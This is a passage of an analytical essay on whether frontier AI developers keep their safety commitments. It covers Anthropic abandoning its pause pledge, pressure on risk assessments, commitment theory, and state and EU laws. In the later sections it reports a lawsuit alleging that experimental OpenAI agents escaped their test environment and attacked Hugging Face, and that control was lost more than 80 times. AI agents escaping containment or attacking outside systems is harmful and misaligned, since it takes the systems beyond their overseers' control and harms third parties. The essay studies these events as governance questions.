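Habryka's claim is too strong if he means it literally. A rule constrains a company to some extent if changing it takes a year and embarrasses the company. But Karnofsky also wants future revisions to be somewhat easier, and wants people to judge each one on its merits without a presumption against loosening. Mowshowitz replies that public anger at broken commitments was what enforced them. If outsiders did as Karnofsky asks, a developer would risk less by making a promise, and outsiders would have less reason to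 believe it.

### Revising, promising and what Anthropic owes

The two sides agree more than the tone of the argument suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it, but also that the company should answer for breaking a promise. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because the old policy required it. Mowshowitz adds that almost nobody wants the company to pause senselessly just because it promised to.

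Whether Anthropic should have made the promise is a separate question. The promise seems to have done some good. Anthropic built stronger safeguards because of it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A heavily qualified promise might have achieved less. But Anthropic suspected in 2023 that it could not meet the later requirements without help from governments, and it could have said so next to the commitment to pause. Its mistake was more in letting people believe the policy would hold without that help than in adopting a demanding policy.

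A justified change of mind can still leave obligations. If you promise to meet a friend and stop on the way to help at a car accident, you have done the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation, and a call if you can make one. Pettit's account of pledges implies the same, since a company that pledges to act gives up the excuse of having changed its mind. The people with the best claim on Anthropic are those who joined it, supported it or softened their criticism because of the commitment. They can reasonably demand a candid explanation and enough warning to reconsider their own decisions, though not a pause that would do more harm than good.

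Anthropic has given a fairly candid account of the change, and Mowshowitz credits it for changing the rule before any model had forced it to. It did less well at warning the public. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and many had seen near-final drafts at least three months before it appeared. The public saw the new policy on the day it took effect. In March and May 2025, Anthropic had published two versions that kept the pause commitment. These versions were not false, because the company had not yet decided to remove it. But someone who took a job there that summer because of the commitment would have wanted to know that colleagues were already discussing its removal.

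Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic has lost the right to use the word "committed" without qualification, and should instead say what it intends to do. The company has not followed this advice. In version 3.4 of its policy, the appendix containing its remaining promises to delay is still titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

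## How to tell weakness from insincerity and from a change of mind

Anyone deciding how far to rely on Anthropic's remaining commitments needs to know why it dropped the earlier one. Weakness of will, insincerity and a change of mind could each explain it, but we would expect different surrounding circumstances in each case.

A company that reasonably changed its mind should be able to point to something it learned after making the promise. A weak-willed company is more likely to revise its promise as the sacrifices involved become clear, for a reason it knew all along but only now finds decisive. An insincere company has little reason to prepare to keep its promise, except where outsiders might notice.

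| Sign | Weakness of will | Insincerity | Reasonable change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company know its stated reason when it promised? | Usually | Perhaps | No, or it misjudged how much the reason mattered |
| When did it change the promise? | When the cost was close or had arrived | Before the promise could bind it | When it learned something relevant |
| Had it put resources into keeping the promise? | Yes, but less into the hardest parts | Only where outsiders would notice | Yes, while the reasons held |
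| Did it put something costly in its place? | Something easier | Something cheap and visible | Whatever now serves the same purpose |
| Does it admit a failure? | Perhaps later, when the pressure has eased | It denies having promised | It admits that the promise was a mistake |
| Would its reasoning excuse any future breach? | Often | Yes | No |

Most of these signs distinguish only one explanation from the others. For example, heavy spending on safeguards counts against insincerity, but a weak-willed company might spend as much as one that changed its mind for good reasons.

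### The signs in February 2026

Anthropic had long known about the reason it emphasized most. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan telling *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors carried on. Yet Habryka, in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says employees never told him that the policy depended on rivals adopting something similar. At most, they said Anthropic might revise it after learning what an effective policy looked like. That fits Karnofsky's explanation of design flaws better than Kaplan's. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, said the company had misjudged how favorable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. A failed forecast is new information of a sort, but the company had not made its promise conditional on it.

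The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and that it had met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the company activated ASL-3, so a sudden loss of nerve seems unlikely. But he was only one adviser, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". By then the company was much closer to having to meet the higher requirements, and Karnofsky thought the last possible moment for a change might come fairly soon. Anthropic therefore acted before it had to do what it had promised, but after it could see roughly how hard that would be. People can also give up a resolution before it takes effect, as when a smoker who plans to quit on Monday abandons the plan on Saturday.

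Anthropic was in a strong commercial position that month. Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead, and Gallagher reported soon afterward that its annualized revenue was nearing $20 billion. It could probably have withstood a short delay, though it had a lot to lose from a long one. Its political position was weaker. Safety had won little support in Washington, and on the day the policy changed, according to Futurism, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, gave Amodei an ultimatum.

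That confrontation cannot explain the revision, which Anthropic had been preparing for a year. But Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in the dispute, which counts against the view that the company drops every principle that threatens its business. He has more hope for companies that take a stand now than for promises to take one later.

The company had also put real resources into keeping its promise, at least for ASL-3. It did less well with ASL-4, the next level. Karnofsky says the urgency had gone and the goals seemed daunting and abstract. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. This looks more like procrastination than insincerity, although if he is right that the goals were out of reach, more effort might not have helped.

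Anthropic's replacements for the pause commitment, mainly the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, required much less sacrifice than a pause. The company made a larger sacrifice in November. Amodei wrote that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January, though some press reports described a delayed release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving a larger group that included senior leaders. Anthropic would also try out a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry.

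It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. Moving staff away from building models is harder to fake. Even so, Anthropic's actions in November are better evidence of how much it values safety in general than of why it changed the policy in February.

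In its announcement, Anthropic admitted that parts of its original plan had not worked, but Kaplan denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Employees such as Thomas were more self-critical, but they criticized how they had presented the promise, not the decision to drop it. We would expect this response if the company had reasonably changed its mind, but also if commercial pressure had changed its judgment, because it would then see nothing to regret in dropping the promise.

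The last sign counts most heavily against Anthropic. Kaplan argued that it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and Anthropic was not adding to the risk. A close competitor will nearly always be going ahead, and Mowshowitz worries that this will become "a basically universal excuse". He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic still promises to delay in certain competitive situations, but not in the one it considers most likely.

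In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects a developer to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a developer to treat a threshold as crossed if a model is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to measure. If he is right, the rules matter less than the developer's current judgment of the danger, and commercial pressure can distort that judgment.

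### Pressure on risk assessments

Karnofsky described such pressure at Anthropic under the old policy. The policy would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own if it declared that a model had crossed either the next threshold for chemical and biological weapons or the higher one for AI research. He thought this could do the company great damage with little visible benefit to the public, so he felt pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and to declare that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. He did not think the pressure had led to unreasonable calls, but he wished it did not exist.

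He expected the same problem to affect the new Risk Reports if the old rule survived. Their writers would constantly have had to argue that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards met the requirements. He thought honesty would be easier without such severe consequences. GovAI likewise notes that the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed could have led to a misleading picture of the risk.

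Karnofsky was defending the new policy, so he had some reason to stress the pressure. But the admission was embarrassing for his employer, and the incentive is plain from the policy itself, so his report of the pressure is easier to accept than his assurance that it did no harm.

### When temptation changes the judgment

The illusion that Socrates described, in which temptation distorts judgment, can also affect how a company judges the facts. Suppose its rule requires a pause if a model has probably crossed a dangerous threshold. The evidence is ambiguous, so the staff have to decide which tests to trust, how much to discount a surprising result, and whether to wait for another study, all while knowing which conclusion would require a pause.

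The effect on each decision can be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff under no pressure would think it 60 percent likely that the model had crossed the threshold, which is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Five people each make one judgment call that leans slightly toward the convenient answer and reduces the odds by a fifth. The final odds are 1.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.49, a probability of 33 percent. The company concludes that the model is probably below the threshold and releases it, though a reviewer might find each of the five calls defensible.

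This company is not akratic, because it acts on its own judgment, and it has not revised its rule. But it resolved to stop in a situation like this one and has not stopped. If commercial pressure caused the error, and the company could have guarded against it, the failure is a form of weakness of will that one might call motivated judgment. It requires only that several employees know what the answer will cost the company, not the inner train of thought that Silver finds missing in companies.

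This kind of weakness is hard to notice from the inside because nobody feels that they are giving in. The staff remember weighing the evidence, but they cannot check what they would have concluded if a pause had not depended on their conclusion. Karnofsky might sincerely say that the company had made no unreasonable calls even if the pressure had slightly biased its conclusions. Outsiders see a company following its published rule, with evidence that could support either answer.

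The same doubt applies to the decision to drop the rule. The company might soon have had to pause, so the conclusion that pausing alone would do no good was very convenient for it. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but the conclusion may still be true.

### What the assessments show

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 left a lot of room for judgment. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. One respondent had never directly answered a key question, which was whether the model had less than a 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements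 to the tools around it. METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its report to make this clear.

Employees are not neutral judges of their company's products, but little depended on their answer. GovAI explains that at this lower research threshold, Anthropic had promised to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It published its sabotage report anyway, and it had been similarly cautious when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. Caution was manageable in both cases, so neither shows what the company would have concluded if the cautious answer had meant stopping for years, and it removed the rule before that could be tested.

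If the threat of a pause was distorting the assessments, they should have become more candid once the threat was gone. The evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two without qualification. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

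Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the confidential material. That week, Anthropic had written in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a few days later it announced that it had.

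It might not have announced this so readily if the announcement had required a pause, which supports Karnofsky's argument for the change. But even without the pause requirement, a company about to sell shares might want to play down such a figure for regulators or play it up for investors.

The August report does not look like a clear case of motivated judgment either. The private version included its writers' doubts, so they had not convinced themselves they were certain. If commercial pressure affected the report, it probably did so when the company decided what to publish.

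### Which records would decide

Together, the signs make outright insincerity unlikely, because Anthropic built expensive safeguards and announced the change before any model made it necessary. They conflict on whether the company was weak-willed. Kaplan's reason was old and could excuse many future breaches, which suggests the company gave up its resolution too readily. Karnofsky's reason came from experience with the policy, and he had argued for revising it for a year, which suggests a change of mind. Both may have described their own reasons accurately, but the company's reason depends more on what persuaded the board.

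The board's papers from early 2026 would therefore be useful. If the directors mostly discussed unreliable tests and wasted effort, Karnofsky's explanation would probably be the company's too. If they mostly discussed falling behind, and nobody asked whether a time-limited pause was possible, over-ready revision would be more likely. Papers from 2023 would be better evidence of whether the commitment was sincere, since they might show whether anyone had worked out how to pay for a pause or warned investors about one. A memo from that year proposing to rewrite the rule before it could ever apply would strongly support the charge of insincerity.

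An investigator could look for motivated judgment by comparing successive drafts of the risk assessments. Honest corrections should sometimes make a model look safer and sometimes more dangerous. If almost all of them made it look safer, especially near thresholds that would have triggered a pause, pressure would be the likely explanation. The investigator could also check whether the evaluators, before seeing the results, wrote down what would count as crossing a threshold.

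Outsiders have little of this material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Seeing the redacted evidence would not remove all doubt, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The records may also not show clearly what was originally promised. Thomas, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, says that no version of the policy, public or secret, made clear exactly what a "commitment" was. Staff relied on the authors' intentions, something like case law, and drafts of clearer policies that took a long time to finish. Anthropic may therefore never have decided whether its promise should hold when competitors refused to stop, and its employees could have given outsiders different answers in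 good faith.

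## What would make a scaling policy binding

Outsiders may never see the records that would explain why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. They could instead ask for promises that depend less on a developer's motives, since even a weak-willed or insincere company will keep a promise if breaking it is hard enough. Economists and political scientists have studied such promises since the 1950s, mostly those made by bargainers and governments.

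### Credible commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argues that an agent can gain by giving up options. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller suspects he would pay more if pressed. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe him, provided the seller can verify the bet and the buyer cannot call it off.

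Promises also need someone to enforce them. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal right to be sued, and that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because people lend more readily to a company they can take to court. By this standard, a developer that keeps its safety policy out of reach of the courts stays free to change course but gives others less reason to rely on its promises.

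Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott show in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can have reason to break a promise even if its goals never change. Suppose it is best that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it will not build dams to protect any. People expect that once the houses are there, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build anyway and the government builds the dams. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but not the best one to carry out later.

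A pause commitment can have the same problem. Much of its benefit to the developer may come early, when it attracts cautious researchers and reassures legislators. Once they have relied on it, the developer has less to gain by keeping it. The developer may then break the commitment without weakness of will, by doing what it judges best at every stage. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that outsiders notice departures, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that new rules for economic policy take effect only after a two-year delay.

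The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguishes two ways a commitment can be credible (*Discretion, Institutions, and the Problem of Government Commitment*, 1991). It has *motivational* credibility if the agent will still want to keep it when the time comes, and *imperative* credibility if the agent will have to, because someone can compel it or has taken away its discretion. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay mostly have motivational credibility, since they apply only where a delay would hurt the company relatively little.

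Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made Homer's story a standard model of self-binding, and Elster applied it to constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he came to doubt the comparison, because framers are often trying to bind other people, such as their opponents or later generations, and because a society has nobody outside it to enforce its constitution.

The first doubt also applies to companies. Executives who write a stopping rule may be binding their successors or their product teams, and a developer that asks lawmakers to adopt its rule may be hoping to bind its rivals. The second doubt applies less to companies, because courts, regulators and business partners can hold a company to a promise if it gives them the means.

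### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a company values releasing a model early at 3 and the harm it would avoid by waiting at 4, so it judges that waiting is better. But its bonuses, sales targets and launch schedule pull toward release with a force of 10 on the same scale. A commitment device would have to add at least 6 in favor of waiting.

| Situation | Pull toward waiting | Pull toward release | What the company does |
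|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 4 | 10 | Releases, against its own judgment |
| Penalty of 16 with a 50 percent chance of enforcement | 4 + 8 = 12 | 10 | Waits |
| Same penalty, but the company can amend the rule at a reputational cost of 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 10 | Amends the rule and releases |
| Same penalty, no amendment, but rivals have released similar models | 1 + 8 = 9 | 10 | Releases |

A penalty of 16 with a 50 percent chance of enforcement has an expected cost of 8, which is enough to keep the company to its rule. The penalty would stop working if the chance of enforcement fell below 37.5 percent, because its expected cost would then be less than 6. Once the company can amend its rule at a cost of 3, even doubling the penalty to 32 would not help, because the company would amend the rule first and never pay the penalty.

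In the last row, the harm that the company can avoid by waiting has fallen from 4 to 1 because of rivals' releases. The company values early release at 3, so, leaving the penalty aside, it now judges release to be best. Breaking a promise that carried no penalty would no longer be weakness of will, provided that the new estimate is honest and the promise was not meant to hold even if rivals released. At the same odds of enforcement, a penalty above 18 would still make the company wait. But the company would be forced to do something it thinks worse, which makes sense only if outsiders trust the original rule more than the new estimate, or care more about the harm than the company does.

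The company could also reduce the pull toward release by ending launch bonuses and arranging its finances to survive a delay. The pull might then fall from 10 to 3, the value the company itself places on early release. It would then wait even without a penalty for releasing early, and its promise would be credible in Shepsle's motivational sense. Outsiders would still have to find out whether it had made those changes.

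### Commitments in a development race

The illustration holds rivals' behavior fixed, although each developer's choice affects the others. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this interaction as a race between two developers for a large prize that takes about 100 steps to reach. At each step, a safe developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in most of the paper's examples, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

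Suppose the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With the paper's prize of 10,000, and ignoring the much smaller costs and income along the way, two safe developers each earn an average of 50 per step. If only one cuts corners, it finishes in two-thirds of the time and wins the whole prize, but has only a 40 percent chance of keeping it, so it averages 100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60 per step. The safe one gets nothing. If both cut corners, each averages 30. Each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, though both would prefer a race in which everyone is safe.

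At this speed, such a conflict arises in the model when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, caution prevails without any intervention. Below it, the developers are better off as a group if they all take the risk. A regulator that punishes every unsafe step can therefore do harm in the model when the danger is low, and it may not know the level of danger in advance.

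Han and colleagues add the option of a mutual promise. Before the race, each developer can offer to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept. If one then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refused to promise. The model has five strategies:

- promise, keep the promise, and punish a partner who breaks it;
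- promise and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others;
- promise and then cut corners;
- refuse to promise and cut corners openly;
- refuse to promise but be safe anyway.

Developers that punish cheats, and those that leave punishment to others, also cut corners when they have no agreement. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Open risk-takers dominate when the danger is low, and developers that promise and punish dominate through the first part of the conflict range. When the danger is high, developers that act safely without promising are the most common. The results are best when punishment slows the cheat much more than the punisher. If it slows both equally, some cheats survive. Punishment by an institution works similarly, but it is less effective in the conflict range if it slows cheats only a little.

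The promise that succeeds in this model is therefore conditional. A developer that promises to be safe does not stay safe while a rival that has made no promise wins the race. This supports an escape clause, but not one that a company can invoke on its own reading of its rivals, since each developer in the model knows whether the other has made a promise and kept it. Developers in the model also cannot amend their promises partway through the race.

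The model also leaves out harm to bystanders. The only loss in a disaster is the careless developer's gains, so the claim that risk-taking is "collectively preferred" at low levels of danger means only that it is better for the developers. If a disaster could kill people outside the race, safety would be worth enforcing at some lower levels of danger too. The model has only two developers in each race, and Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to future work.

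AI developers have mostly made their promises separately, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a mutual agreement. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without crossing a limit on loss.

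### Who can amend, verify and punish

Under current scaling policies, developers control most of the ways out of their own commitments. Anthropic's board can amend its policy after consulting the company's trust. OpenAI has two relevant documents, the Preparedness Framework and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is for regulators. Several executives and an internal safety group can propose changes to the newer document, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to a board committee and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

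A company can also change its rules when a model gets close to a threshold they set. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model approached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI also took on an expense, since its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power required, but outsiders had no say in either decision.

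Reinterpreting a rule can be easier than amending it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog for which Gallagher writes, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the Midas Project considered that rating enough to trigger the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI admitted having no robust way to measure that ability, and that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

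Outside verification depends largely on the developers' consent. OpenAI's newer framework says the company "may" seek advice from external experts. Anthropic requires outside review only in rare cases, although its trust can now ask for more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a more ambitious plan to embed evaluators from several organizations in the company. The evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would make breaches much easier to detect, but Anthropic could presumably withdraw access unless a contract or law prevented it.

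Until 2026, the main punishments for breaking a scaling policy were bad publicity and the loss of staff or customers. These can be severe, depending on how angry people are and whether they have a better company to turn to.

### What the law adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first US law to make developers follow their own safety frameworks. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights, among other topics. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

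SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers or violations, which makes it harder for a company to conceal a breach. But it does not specify how safe a model must be, and it requires a developer to hold back a model only if the developer's own framework commits it to do so.

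New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It creates a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

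The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories agree to define an acceptable level of risk in advance and to proceed with a model only if its risks are within that level. They also submit their frameworks to the European AI Office and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators.

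| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
| Must it hold back a dangerous model? | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it | Yes, if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| Who enforces the rules? | The attorney general | The attorney general, alongside a new state office | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
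| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, roughly what Gallagher reported for Anthropic in early 2026. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Another Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required outside auditors to check, from 2030, whether developers complied with their own protocols. The final law has no such requirement.

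A developer can also comply with SB 53 by changing its framework. It has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. In terms of the illustration, California has added a penalty for breaking the rule but still allows the easier option of changing it. A company that amends its stopping rule on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday may never have to pay a fine.

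SB 53 also applies to fewer models than many people expected. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, which the law also counts. So those models are not "frontier models" under the law, though a commenter pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may qualify.

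McCandlish thinks the same gap kept the rules from covering a July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has been proposing since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, and expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors. If so, Anthropic is asking lawmakers to bind it as well as its rivals, which is some evidence against the more cynical reading of Elster's first doubt.

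### Whether enforcement encourages weaker promises

A law that punishes broken promises but does not require strong ones gives companies a reason to promise less. If breaking a precise rule carries an expected penalty of 8, and nobody could prove a breach of a vague one, a company with any doubt about its future conduct will prefer the vague rule. In the model by Han and colleagues, a developer that wants to take risks can refuse to promise, and everyone can see the refusal. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework, but a developer that wants to keep its freedom can publish one that promises very little.

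Anthropic's separate compliance document is the clearest evidence of this. According to Gallagher, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also keeps its legal and voluntary documents separate. The company says its Frontier Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements", and it reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them.

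Gallagher's conclusion that self-written rules will converge on the weakest seems too strong. OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. The Midas Project notes that this risk is missing from the Preparedness Framework's risk assessments. The legal document also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Since SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, this is an enforceable promise to delay, at least on paper. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and most of its levels for loss of control remain exploratory.

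SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule applies beyond the compliance document, so it could cover a voluntary policy too, but it is better suited to insincerity than to weakness of will. A company that published a pause commitment while privately planning to ignore it might be breaking the law, but one that meant the promise and later gave in to pressure probably would not be.

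### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation is based on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promised to assess new models for each of these risks using a scale of risk tiers. But it published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

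OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's cyber capability as critical, the highest level. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements. The Midas Project answers that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so its results cannot replace the missing ones.

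The allegation seems strongest on loss of control. The Frontier Governance Framework states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of its assessments under its framework. If OpenAI made this assessment, it should have published a summary when it released the model. If it didn't make the assessment, it may have failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI could reply that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The case is weaker for harmful manipulation, because the framework defines no tiers for it and calls the company's approach exploratory.

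California's official action has centered on the Hugging Face attack. In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state had demanded information from OpenAI and was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The state sued OpenAI in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

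The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. These laws may suit the state better. The attack may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53, which covers loss of control if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Unfair competition law also lets a court order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework. If the state wins, developers will learn that public assurances about safety can be enforceable even when they are not in a compliance document. They may respond by giving fewer assurances, or by taking more care to keep them.

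### Closing the cheapest exits

The most direct way to strengthen a scaling policy would be to delay amendments, as Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic policy. Suppose any weakening of a stopping rule took effect six months after the company published the change. A company that wanted to release a model next week could no longer do so by changing the rule, and outsiders would have time to object. The delay would also help separate passing temptations from lasting reasons, though imperfectly, because competition can last for years and a company might start amending its rule well before it needed to.

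A delay can also keep a bad rule in force, which is Karnofsky's worry about rigid promises. A company would therefore need a faster way to correct real mistakes, and someone other than its executives, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, could decide which changes qualify. The company could still tighten its rules at any time.

Someone outside the company could also write the standards. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules and companies do not choose how auditors will judge them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments set the required outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball, however, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. This is a good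 reason to keep detailed technical requirements out of statutes, but it does not justify letting a developer decide whether it has complied.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself wanted California to go beyond reporting requirements. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would cover a danger that release rules miss, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the certified assessors and many of the evaluation methods that a separate OpenAI proposal for regulation relies on do not yet exist.

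A binding law would add a penalty and also let a company prevent more harm by waiting. In the illustration, the harm a company can avoid by waiting falls from 4 to 1 when its rivals release similar models. If the law made the rivals wait too, the figure would stay near 4, and the company would again judge waiting best. That would answer Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause commitment, but only if the law covered every developer close enough to the frontier to take Anthropic's place.

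## How far developers have kept their safety commitments

The laws that could hold developers to their safety policies are too new to have much of a track record, but developers have been making public promises since 2023, long enough to compare those promises with their conduct. Scorecards cover the most companies, but they mainly measure what companies choose to publish. Single episodes, such as a paused training run, reveal more about a company's priorities, but they are few, and outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account.

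### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and publish their models' capabilities and limitations. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

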